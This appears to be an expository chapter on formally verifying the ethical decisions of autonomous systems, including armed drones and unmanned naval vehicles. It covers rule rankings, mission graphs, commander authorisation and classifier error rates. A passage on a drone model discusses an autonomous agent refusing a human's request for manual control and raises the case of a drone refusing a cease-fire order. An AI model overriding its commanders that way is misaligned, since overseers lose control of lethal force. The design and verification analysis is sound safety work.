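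These properties are weaker than the selection rule. Suppose a faulty agent fails to escape by turning left and then chooses the emergency landing. The rule prefers returning to base, which violates one principle instead of three. The agent would still pass all four checks, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, which is at least as grave as anything the landing violates. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always takes the best option. Anyone who commissions such a proof should ask for a property that compares whole plans.

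The team's journal paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), guarantees only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's labels. If the planner overlooks a cyclist on the road or fails to suggest an empty field, the agent can make a bad choice even though every property still holds. AJPF's property language has no terms for ethics, so the team stored the labels and the list of untried plans as extra beliefs inside the agent. They call this undesirable because beliefs added only for verification can change how a program runs.

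### A robot that predicts outcomes

A group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot with a "consequence engine" that simulates each action the robot could take, predicts what will happen to the robot and to people nearby, and removes the actions with the worst outcomes. In tests, other small robots stood in for the people. They rolled towards a hole, and the first robot could save them by getting in their way, because their software made them swerve to avoid it. It succeeded every time when one was in danger, but when two were, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

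Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. The new engine first keeps the actions least harmful to humans, then narrows those to the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. The researchers replaced the physical world with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. The robot can reach any square in one move, and at each step each of two humans has an even chance of moving towards the hole.

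| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the robot always reach its goal? | Proved |
| Do both humans always stay out of the hole? | Not proved, because the hole may lie between the robot and a human |
| If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, does the human stay out of the hole? | Proved for each human |
| How likely is each human to fall in? | Never for the first, 71.875 per cent for the second |

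The last row comes from PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Both it and the row above are correct, though they look inconsistent. The robot makes its first move before either human is in danger, and goes to the far corner because that is the safe square nearest its goal. From there, the hole blocks its way to the second human. By the time the robot detects the danger, it has no safe path, so the property about rescues does not apply.

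The engine looks only one action ahead, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recognise a move that will leave it with only unethical options later. An armed drone with the same limitation could move so far from its convoy that every remaining option is bad, then correctly choose the least bad one and satisfy its specification. To prevent this, the specification also needs properties about earlier decisions. One such property is that an acceptable option always remains open, but AJPF's linear temporal logic cannot express it.

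The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF confirmed that the engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if all the others do too. It also confirmed that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action either does the same or harms the human.

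This second result is more general because it holds for any predictions the simulator might supply. For the same reason, it does not show that the predictions are true. A real robot's performance would depend on the simulator, which the team did not verify.

### A faithful program with the wrong ranking

These proofs show that a program follows its ranking, and they can succeed even if the ranking is bad. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that errors can enter both when people write the rules down and when engineers program them.

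The first Ethan article accidentally shows how reversing a ranking changes the agent's choice. An aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and damage itself and some runway lights, turn right and perhaps hit a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst violation, and the agent turns left. But the program printed in the article reverses the ranks, with damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and a collision with the manned one at 1. Under the article's selection rule, that program would carry straight on. This is presumably a misprint, since the article reports a left turn. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of test problems for learning agents, includes such reversals deliberately, and swapping two norms in its "morality chains" reverses which one the agent should put first.

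A proof catches a reversed ranking only if its properties come from the commander's original order of priorities rather than the program's own list. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* takes a similar approach in civilian work. It derives properties from a stated rule for ordering conflicting moral rules, then proves that the agent satisfies them.

Dennis and Fisher reject a common answer to doubts about the ranking, which is that a system is correct by construction if its stakeholders (the people who use it or have to live with it) approve an explicit list of values. Their reason is a program they helped to write for a smart home. The program used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one.

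In the example, the house is on fire and it is dark. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. Turning on the lights and calling for an evacuation has a total value of +9. But people need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on, which has a negative value, was therefore a means to people's safety, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

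Each line of that model looks reasonable, and a stakeholder could easily have approved them all. The developers did not foresee the result and could not at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the resource use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would remove the −1 from the chain that leads to safety.

The example is convincing against approval of a list of values. It is less so against asking stakeholders at all, because they could also be asked what the house should do in a fire, and almost anyone could answer that. Dennis and Fisher's own proposal makes use of such answers. They recommend checking two kinds of property:

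- **The program follows its theory.** The agent always takes the least unethical option according to its ranking. In another of their studies, a robot governor ranked tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and AJPF confirmed that it broke the third law only if every other task broke the first or second.
- **The theory gives the right answer in known cases.** The house always calls for an evacuation if there is a fire, whether it is day or night and whatever else is happening.

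The second kind resembles a test, except that a checker can vary every detail that shouldn't affect the answer. For ROE, a commander and a legal adviser could write down situations where they agree on the answer, and engineers could check each one across all the weather, fuel states and message orders in the environment model.

People may agree only on the easy cases, though. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) reports that some philosophers think certain dilemmas have no right answer, while others think most conflicts are between prima facie duties, which count for something but give way to stronger ones, as when someone breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident. Ethan's ranking treats every principle as a prima facie duty.

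### Weights, degrees and assigned tasks

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight and has the agent choose the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. It identifies conditions under which existing optimisation software can find that decision, and under which the best choice given the agent's beliefs is also the best given the facts.

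With weights, several small violations can outweigh a serious one, which a ranking doesn't allow. Suppose breaking the hospital rule has a weight of 10 and missing a routine report has a weight of 3. A drone would break the hospital rule to avoid missing four reports, because their combined weight is 12. Under Ethan's ranking, it would miss any number of reports before breaking the hospital rule. A reviewer can see this from the order of the list, but with weights someone has to work out which combinations of violations outweigh others.

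In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) write rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "the risk is high" to be partly true. Their case study is medical. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which facts lead to which conclusions, and search it for rules that are missing, contradictory, circular or redundant. This checks the rules before any agent uses them, but a rulebook could have none of these flaws and still rank protecting property above protecting people.

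An agent's task can also conflict with a chance to do more good elsewhere. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested five agent designs in a simulated search and rescue. In their illustration, the user assigns the agent to rescue John, and it notices Sheila on the way. An agent that combines a points score with a rule against entering hazardous areas goes to Sheila by a safe route, and John's time runs out. The score is calculated only until the agent picks Sheila up, so it misses any harm that the detour causes later, much as the consequence engine did. The "dutiful" design first checks whether a detour would make John's rescue impossible. It rescues John and then heads for a third victim, Max. The team tested the dutiful agent but did not prove that it always keeps its commitments.

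### Prohibitions that no agent may trade

Ethan's designers assumed that it would operate only in civilian settings, where ranking rules this way makes sense. A good pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save a life, so those rules can rank low. Some rules of war have no such exception. For example, the principle of distinction forbids attacking civilians even if every alternative is worse for the attacker.

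Ranking the prohibition on attacking civilians above all other rules is not enough, because a ranking always produces a winner or a tie. If the planner returned only two plans that both attacked civilians, Ethan would carry out the one with fewer other violations. The property would still hold, since no better plan was available. A weapon therefore has to discard forbidden plans before it ranks the rest, as Arkin's governor did.

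Two recent civil proposals separate forbidden actions from merely undesirable ones. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives each ethical property a priority and a marker that shows whether it is a hard rule. An action that breaks a hard rule ranks below any action that does not. The system is also meant to report when no admissible action exists or when two actions tie, so that a person can decide. However, if both actions being compared break a hard rule, the comparison routine printed in the paper still compares their priorities and can select one of them. A weapon that used this routine would need other code to stop the agent from acting on that result.

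In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith's 2025 model of an unmanned aircraft preparing for take-off replaces every forbidden step with a loop that leaves the aircraft where it is. With 40 obstacles, the model checker answered each query in under 120 milliseconds. Most of the queries test whether some suitable path exists, such as one that ends in take-off. A positive result shows that a permitted path is available, but not that the aircraft's program would take it.

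Staying put is a sensible default on a taxiway. The closest equivalent for a weapon is holding fire, which is nearly always possible and breaks no prohibition on attacks. But holding fire can still get people killed, either on the drone's own side or among civilians under attack by someone else. The planner therefore has to label it with the harm it would allow. Dennis and Fisher's definition of an ethical principle permits this because it covers what the agent allows as well as what it causes. Without the label, the planner would treat holding fire as harmless, and the drone would let the attackers destroy the convoy even though the drone's proofs were still valid.

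Ethan's way of handling failed plans would be dangerous here. Once an Ethan agent has tried a plan for its current goal, it removes that plan from the list. This works for an aircraft that has turned left and still has an intruder ahead. But a drone built the same way would hold fire once, find that the attack on the convoy continued, and move on to a plan with a more serious violation.

A specification for the convoy drone could deal with these problems through three separate properties:

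□ (A fire(t) → B lawfulTarget(t))

□ B available(holdFire)

□ (B violates(r) → B othersAsBad(r))

The first has no exceptions and doesn't depend on the ranking. A full specification would treat proportionality the same way, with a commander's judgement as the belief. The second keeps "hold fire" on the list however often the drone has tried it. The third is Ethan's property, and r may stand only for rules the commander has agreed the program may break, such as the 500-metre distance.

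Somebody still has to decide whether defending the convoy outranks keeping the required distance from the hospital. American ROE preserve the right of unit self-defence, so for a human unit under attack, self-defence would presumably come first. It is less clear whether the same applies to an uncrewed drone protecting other people. An engineer who gave the convoy rank 4 and the hospital distance rank 3 would be making that decision without the authority to make it. If the commander has not ranked the two rules, it is safer for the drone to treat the plans as tied, ask a person, and hold fire until it gets an answer, although the attackers may destroy the convoy while it waits.

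## Checking mission orders and human authorisation before launch

A commander can settle some conflicts between rules in advance by writing into the orders what the vehicle must do when a rule gets in the way of its task. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee of the US Naval Postgraduate School have built a method on this idea. They check a vehicle's orders, and the officer who approves the orders stays responsible for the result. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) argues that naval units already follow orders and rules of engagement under loose supervision without ethical quandaries, and that robots should work the same way. The method is a military proposal for unmanned ships, submarines and aircraft, and most tests have been simulations.

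### Three levels of control

The team's control software, the Rational Behavior Model, dates from 1993 and copies the chain of command on a submarine.

- The **strategic level** corresponds to the commanding officer. It chooses the next goal, using only logic, with no sense of distance or continuous time.
- The **tactical level** corresponds to the officers on watch. It plans routes, searches areas and keeps the vehicle's picture of its surroundings.
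- The **execution level** corresponds to the crew at the controls. It moves the rudders and sets the engine speed in real time.

The strategic level starts a goal and waits for the tactical level, which eventually replies that the goal has succeeded, that it has failed, or that continuing would break a constraint. This reply determines the next goal. The strategic level is therefore a decision layer, but it is much simpler than a Gwendolen agent because it responds only to the latest reply and keeps no beliefs.

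The team chose this simplicity after its experience with its first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, which worked out its missions in the 1990s by logical inference from rules and facts. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that Phoenix performed well at sea, but that the researchers became convinced nobody can, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they switched to a finite plan and checked every possible outcome. No method can verify every program that reasons from rules, but AJPF has verified particular ones.

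### A mission with 18 possible sequences

In the team's standard example, an underwater vehicle must search two areas, take a sample and meet another vehicle. The table starts with the last goal because that makes counting easier.

| Goal | After success | After failure | Possible sequences from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted | 1 + 1 = 2 |
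| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2. Take a sample from area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 10 + 8 = 18 |

The mission can therefore unfold in 18 ways, few enough for a person to try them all. The tester takes the place of the vehicle. The program outputs a goal, the tester types "succeed" or "fail", and the program outputs the next goal. The strategic level receives the same replies from a person, a simulator or a real submarine, so this tests the mission logic that will run at sea.

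The formal version is called a Mission Execution Automaton. It consists of a finite set of goals and endings, Q, a starting goal, a command to the tactical level for each goal, and a transition function

δ : (Q \ F) × Γ → Q

where F is the set of endings and Γ the set of possible replies. For example, δ(sample area A, failure) = return. The program that runs any such mission takes 14 lines of the logic programming language Prolog, five of which handle communication with the tester. This mission takes another 28. A careful reviewer can read all 42 lines, although the tactical and execution software beneath them is much larger.

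A tester still has to know what each ending means. In one run that Brutzman and colleagues published in 2013, the vehicle fails to get its sample and returns without searching area B, but the program reports that the mission succeeded. Nine of the 18 sequences end in "mission complete", including one in which every goal except the return fails.

Adding the third reply increases the count. In the team's later test runs, the vehicle goes straight to the rendezvous after a constraint on goal 1, returns home after one on goal 4, and aborts the mission after one on goal 5. Suppose also that it returns home after a constraint on the sampling and goes to the rendezvous after one on the second search. Working down the table again then gives counts of 3, 9, 27, 33 and 69.

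Testers can manage 69 sequences, but a chain of ten goals that moves on to the next goal after any reply has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Since the next goal depends only on the current goal and the reply, testers can instead check each of the 30 branches once. These checks show that the program follows the plan, but not that every sequence makes sense. For instance, if the vehicle were meant to hand over the sample at the rendezvous, some sequences would send it there without the sample.

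Trying every sequence also achieves little unless someone compares the results with the orders. The 2013 paper states that if the vehicle cannot ethically search area A, it should go to goal 4, the rendezvous. In the test run printed with that rule, the tester replies that the search would be unethical, but the program proceeds to goal 3, area B, so either the rule or the program is wrong.

### Recognising a constraint in time

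The method depends on the tactical level reporting outcomes correctly. If the vehicle strays into a shipping lane without detecting it, it can report success, and the strategic level will move on as planned. The team cannot rule this out by exhaustive testing, because tactical behaviours such as searching an unmapped area contain loops and need a memory of where the vehicle has been. A timer makes a search that runs too long count as a failure, but it does not catch a breach that the vehicle fails to detect.

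The example mission has six constraints:

1. Navigation stays accurate to within acceptable limits.
2. All safety equipment works.
3. All mission systems work during the searches and the sampling.
4. Until it heads home, the vehicle stays 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.
5. It can detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres.
6. It stays at least 1,000 metres from any vessel it detects.

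The fourth of these depends on the first, because a vehicle that has lost its position can't calculate its distance from a shipping lane. The sixth depends on the fifth, because the vehicle can't avoid a ship it hasn't detected.

Detection must also come early enough for the vehicle to act. Suppose a ship approaches head-on at 10 metres a second, holding its course, and the vehicle moves at 2 metres a second and cannot dive out of the way. If the vehicle takes the best possible escape course as soon as it detects the ship at 5,000 metres, the closest they come is

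5,000 × 2/10 = 1,000 metres.

The vehicle meets the constraint with no margin. If it waits 30 seconds before moving, the ship is 300 metres nearer and the closest approach falls to 940 metres. Against a ship moving at 15 metres a second, the closest approach is only 667 metres even if the vehicle responds immediately. An order to report an "impending" violation is therefore incomplete until someone works out how early the warning must come. For some constraints, the sensors cannot give a warning early enough.

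Other constraints are hard to test at any distance. Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint question to have a determinable yes-or-no answer, which may come from a supervising person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors. A sensor can check whether the vehicle is deeper than 20 metres, but the orders have to leave a person to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. The team also chose a favourable environment. They note that there are few civilians underwater and that charts show most seabed infrastructure, so distinction and proportionality cause fewer problems there than on land.

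### What the Mission Execution Ontology checks

Before anyone tests the mission, other software looks for gaps and contradictions in the orders. Planners write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format with 12 types of goal, such as "search", "patrol" and "attack". They then translate them into the terms of the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms may relate, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from those rules. The rules include these:

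- A mission starts with exactly one goal, and every other goal in it can follow from that one.
- A goal has at most one next goal for each of the three replies.
- A constraint on the mission applies to every goal in it.
- A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can carry out every goal and recognise every constraint.

The last rule addresses the central condition directly, but it relies only on what someone has declared about the vehicle. If an engineer records that its sonar can detect ships at 5,000 metres, the reasoner uses that figure, even if the sonar can detect them only at 2,000 metres in rough water.

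The rule was also hard to implement. The team used OWL, a standard ontology language that treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded whether the vehicle can recognise a constraint, the reasoner finds no contradiction. The team found it easier to express the rule in the other direction, as "if a vehicle can perform a mission, then it can recognise all the mission's constraints". That version is risky because if a planner wrongly declares that the vehicle can perform the mission, the reasoner infers that it can recognise every constraint. Brutzman and colleagues ran queries over the orders in 2020, and a query can avoid this problem by listing every constraint for which the records show no matching capability.

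Two other gaps need separate checks. The rule "at most one next goal" also allows no next goal, so an order that omits the constraint branch breaks none of the listed rules. The ontology also cannot state the ban on loops as a general rule, so additional software has to check for them.

A complete and consistent set of orders can still be wrong. If nobody writes a constraint about hospitals, the reasoner has no basis for flagging the omission. One of the team's examples describes a search at depths of 25 to 50 metres, but the machine-readable order beside it specifies 25 to 75 metres. Both orders are valid, so only someone who knows what the commander wanted can choose between them.

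The vehicle must also receive the orders that the commander approved. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures, which show who issued an order and whether anyone has altered it, and a shared ledger that would reveal missing messages. They warn that losing a single message, perhaps one about permission, could amount to losing control of lethal force. The ledger helps less during jamming, because a vehicle that receives no later messages cannot detect that an earlier one is missing.

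### Four naval missions

The 2020 report applies the method to four missions of increasing difficulty. Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, paid for the work, and one of its engineers was a co-author.

| Mission | What the vehicle does | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Finds the sailor and stays close until rescue | It must keep out of the rescuers' way, though a person nearby can take control |
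| Lifeboat tracking | Follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon | Contact with the ship may fail, and fuel may run low |
| Pirate boats | Overtakes pirates chasing a merchant ship, warns them, and attacks if the commander orders it | The mission is long and may escalate to lethal force |
| Hospital ship decoy | Guards a naval force and picks up a warship's signals coming from a hospital ship | An enemy has planted the signals to provoke an attack |

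The team wrote the hospital ship mission in two versions. In the first, the vehicles detect the signals and immediately attack, which the report calls a war crime. In the second, they must first classify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a person must confirm the classification and authorise any lethal force. When the person notices the deception, the vehicles report the threat and search for the real enemy instead of attacking. If the person is deceived too, the orders permit the attack.

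A mission graph makes it easy to check that the vehicle cannot attack without the commander's authorisation. Suppose an invented mission has four goals: identify the target, ask the commander, attack, and return. The only branch leading to "attack" should be the one for success at "ask the commander". A reviewer can check this by deleting that branch and seeing whether the vehicle can still reach "attack". If the commander doesn't answer within a set time, "ask the commander" fails and the vehicle returns. Because the commander may later withdraw the authorisation, the orders also have to make "the authorisation is still in force" a constraint on the attack itself, and the vehicle must be able to recognise when it no longer holds.

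Testing every possible sequence requires a plan without loops, but the team found that the pirate mission needed loops, with human checkpoints to help avoid deadlock. Limiting how often a loop can repeat makes the number of sequences finite again. For example, if the vehicle may warn the pirates at most three times, planners can write the warnings as three separate goals. Brutzman and colleagues recommend writing such limits into the orders, though a model checker can handle loops without them.

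By the 2020 report, people had run a simulated eight-phase sailor-overboard mission interactively in Prolog and Lisp, and the team had laid out all four missions in its vehicle simulator. It had yet to test every choice in every mission automatically or run field experiments with the new method. Earlier sea trials only partly support the method. Aries carried out missions with success and failure branches in Monterey Bay, but neither Aries nor Phoenix had ethical constraints in its mission software, so the report's evidence for the constraint branch comes from simulation.

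### Model checking decisions shared by people and drones

The naval graph includes the commander only as a source of replies. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) models the people as agents too. In its civil example, two teams search a disaster area with three drones. "Bronze" commanders watch the video and can fly a drone by hand, "silver" commanders assign tasks, and planning software suggests routes. The model has 11 agents, including one for the weather and other surroundings, and represents each agent, human or machine, as a small program that moves between states.

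The researchers used MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents. It accepts computation tree logic, in which AG means "always, on every path" and AX means "in the next state, on every path". It also has an operator for knowledge. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. Knowledge in this sense is always true, unlike a Gwendolen agent's beliefs, which may be false.

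The team wrote 31 formulas about safety, ethics and control. One requires the silver commander to stop the second drone as soon as the first loses contact. Others cover a bronze commander's request to fly a drone by hand, which the drone should refuse if it is avoiding a collision or its battery is low. MCMAS ran in 9.5 seconds on a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. AJPF took far longer to check far fewer states of the civil aircraft's program, but MCMAS handles huge sets of states together and checks only a design, so the comparison is little help in judging which tool is better.

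The formulas for manual control don't state the restriction they are meant to enforce. The first is, in simplified notation,

AG (manualRequest → AX manualAllowed)

Read literally, this says that every request leads to permission. The refusal is written into the model of the commander, who can enter manual control only if the drone is not in one of the two excluded states. Unless the definition of "manualRequest" also excludes those states, the formula does not test it. A direct version would be

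AG (manualControl → ¬(avoidingCollision ∨ lowBattery))

The designers of a weapon would also have to decide which human commands it may refuse. Refusing a request to steer during an emergency may be sensible, but few commanders would accept a drone that could refuse an order to cease fire.

Another case concerns authorisation. A failing drone can crash only into the team's own hangar or a public car park. It needs the silver commander's permission to hit the hangar, and if the commander refuses, it must crash into the car park. MCMAS reported a violation of the formula on authorisation, and Abeywickrama and colleagues traced it to a run in which the commander had refused. The drone had done nothing wrong in that run. A property that fails when a person says no requires consent, when it should require the drone to respect the answer:

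AG (crashIntoHangar → authorised)

Here "authorised" has to stay true from the commander's permission until the crash.

In the model, people also respond unrealistically fast. One formula requires the commander to accept or reject the request in the next state. More generally, agents in MCMAS see one another's actions immediately, which Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Real commanders get tired and radio links fail, so a model for a weapon would need at least two more outcomes, a late answer and no answer.

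### Two styles of proof

The naval method checks the orders, while AJPF checks the program that carries them out. The human-drone study resembles AJPF in most respects, but it checks a model rather than working code.

| | Checking the orders | Checking the decision program |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Mission planners, in a fixed vocabulary, for the commander to approve | Engineers, who translate legal or operational rules into logic |
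| What is exhaustive | Every sequence of replies to the goals, if the plan has no loops | Every path through the program or model that the environment model allows |
| What the check takes as true | That the vehicle's replies are correct | That the sensor reports, and any modelled people, match reality |
| What a commander can read | The goals, the constraints and what happens after each reply | Counterexamples and some of the plans, usually with an engineer's help |
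| What happens when the mission changes | Planners test the new graph | Engineers may have to revise the properties and repeat the check |

The naval method tests the order itself, which is a clear advantage for a commander. Its weakness is that the difficult questions lie in how the replies are decided. "Search area A" and "attack" are single boxes on the graph, but either may involve thousands of decisions that the graph does not show.

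The two methods could support each other. A verified agent could run the tactical level, with AJPF checking that it always reports a constraint it believes it is about to break:

□ (B breachImminent(c) → ◇ A report(c))

Here c stands for any constraint in the orders. This would supply some of the assumptions behind the mission graph. Engineers would still have to show that the agent's belief is correct. They would also have to show that the warning comes in time, using a calculation like the one for the approaching ship.

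## When the program's beliefs are wrong

Whether engineers check a vehicle's orders or its decision program, the result depends on what the perception layer reports. Suppose a drone's program has this property:

□ (A fire(t) → ¬B protected(t))

AJPF has explored every path through the program and found that the drone never fires at a target it believes is protected. The drone then comes across a clinic in a former warehouse with no emblem on its roof. The classifier labels the building "warehouse", so the program never forms the belief that it is protected. A commander who sees the same label authorises the attack, and the drone destroys the clinic without violating the property that the engineers proved.

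### The missing half of the proof

The stricter wording on the invented ROE card, which requires a positive belief before firing, guards against missing information but not against a false report. To rule out the attack on the clinic, the engineers need a second formula:

□ (protected(t) → B protected(t))

The first "protected" has no B in front of it, so it refers to the building itself, not to the program's database. Together, the two formulas imply that the program does not fire on a protected target, because if a target is protected, the program believes that it is, and if the program believes that, it does not fire.

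AJPF can prove the first formula, but the second concerns buildings and cameras, which are not part of the program. Engineers could add buildings to the environment model and let a simulated classifier mislabel them. The checker would then return the attack on the clinic as a counterexample, as it would for any program that fires based on the classifier's labels. The check passes only if the environment model excludes the wrong label, which means assuming the second formula.

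Published studies openly assume that the program's beliefs are accurate. Webster and colleagues write of their simulated civil aircraft that "we assume that sensors are always accurate", since the sensors read true values from the simulation. They add that model checking can handle inaccurate sensors, but their study does not cover this. In the patrol-drone model of Archibald and colleagues, the program's beliefs become an exact copy of the surroundings each time it perceives them, so the drone cannot overlook a missing person below it. The team assumes that some other mechanism has already turned the sensor data into symbols.

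The gap between what a program believes and what is true also affects how people investigate a failure. A car may speed because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue that certifiers sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. It also reports that most existing standards contain little, if anything, about uncertainty.

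### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier misses 2 per cent of protected sites and a fleet of drones encounters 500 such sites during a campaign. The expected number of misses is 0.02 × 500 = 10, and the chance of no misses is about 1 in 24,000. A miss does not always lead to an attack, because the program also needs authorisation and a reason to fire. But a proof about the decision layer does not reduce the number of misses.

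One remedy is to observe the site three times and treat it as protected if the classifier identifies it as protected at least once. How much this helps depends on why the classifier fails.

| Cause of the misses | Miss rate after three looks | Expected misses in 500 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, so the errors are independent | 0.02³, or 8 in a million | 0.004 |
| Half chance, half a lasting cause | about 1 per cent | about 5 |
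| A lasting cause, so the errors are fully correlated | 2 per cent | 10 |

In the middle row, a tarpaulin hides the emblem at one site in every hundred, and random noise causes the other misses. Taking three looks eliminates nearly all the misses caused by noise but none of those caused by tarpaulins. A second type of sensor would help only if the tarpaulin did not block it too. Extra looks also produce more false alarms. If each look wrongly reports 5 per cent of lawful targets as protected, three independent looks will block attacks on about 14 per cent of them.

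A buyer might therefore demand a much better classifier, say one that misses fewer than 1 site in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes enough trials that a classifier with exactly that miss rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

The testers need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one trial fails. The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the errors depend mainly on the building, 30,000 video frames of the same 50 clinics may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. Fifty trials without a failure show only that the miss rate is below about 6 per cent.

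### Putting error rates into the model

Probabilistic model checking can calculate how often sensor errors lead to a violation. In 2011, Webster and colleagues used PRISM to check the rule that a civil aircraft turns right when another approaches head-on. With a perfect sensor, the simulated aircraft always complied. With a sensor that detects an approaching aircraft 95 per cent of the time, the probability of complying throughout a run fell to 0.867. This figure is lower than 0.95 probably because a run can contain several encounters. Independent errors would give 0.90 for two encounters and 0.86 for three.

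The team modelled missed aircraft but not false alarms, which they considered less of a problem for this rule. On a weapon, either error can be dangerous, depending on the belief. The program might miss that something is protected, or wrongly identify it as a military objective.

The 95 per cent was an assumed figure, but *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used measured error rates for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre-line and which way it points. A controller uses these estimates to steer, which changes what the camera sees next. Closed-loop analysis is the study of this whole cycle.

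The researchers did not model the camera or the network's 24 layers. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers, sorted its estimates into a few categories, and counted how often each true state led to each report. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
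| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the PRISM model, these percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a report at random, with probabilities that depend on the aircraft's true state, the controller chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre-line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

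By a hand calculation from the published code, an aircraft on the centre-line and pointing straight ahead has a 39 per cent chance of turning needlessly at the first step because of a perception error. It has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the heading limit by the end of the second step. The coarse categories may make the danger look greater than it is, but an aircraft could not be certified on these figures.

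The table also shows why average accuracy is not enough. TaxiNet put the aircraft in the right position category in 62 per cent of all images. It was right in 84 per cent of images when the aircraft was near the centre-line but only 25 per cent when it was far to the left, probably because most of the training scenes followed the centre-line. A system that drifts can therefore reach the states in which its perception is worst. A drone whose classifier learned mainly from overhead images could have the same problem when it approaches a target at a low angle.

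Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are representative and that conditions do not change. Their model also draws each step's error independently. If low sun causes the network to misread the heading, it will probably misread the next image too, so the model has the same weakness as the three looks at the clinic. The table contains a zero because TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft pointing left, and the model treats this error as impossible. But 2,101 images without such an error show only that its rate is below about 0.14 per cent.

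Confidence intervals address part of this problem. TaxiNet recognised a right heading in 1,017 of 1,972 images, so the true rate probably lies between 49.4 and 53.8 per cent, and a cautious analysis should cover that whole range. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a tool that does this, but it could not analyse more than four steps in two hours.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, put the ranges into the model from the start and have the checker assume the worst values within them. They then collect data where the system will operate and calculate the probability that its error rates there fall within the same ranges. This gives a two-part guarantee. For example, there may be a 90 per cent probability that the model fits the new place and, if it does, at least 99 per cent of runs are safe. If the new place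 differs too much, the first number drops, so the user can see the problem. The US Air Force Research Laboratory partly funded the work, but the researchers tested it on a simulated route-following task and a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill.

### Proofs about the neural network

Other researchers try to prove something about the network itself. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. Suppose a tiny network calls a building a clinic whenever 3x − 2y + 0.1 is positive, where x and y are the brightness of two pixels. For an image with x = 0.5 and y = 0.7, the result is 0.2, so the label is "clinic". If each pixel can change by up to 0.03, the result can fall by at most 3 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.15, so it stays positive. This proves that the network gives the same label to infinitely many images.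 If each pixel can change by 0.05, the result can fall to −0.05 and the label can change.

Real networks have many layers, and the best tools compute upper and lower limits for each layer in turn. If the limits on the network's output are too loose to decide the question, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

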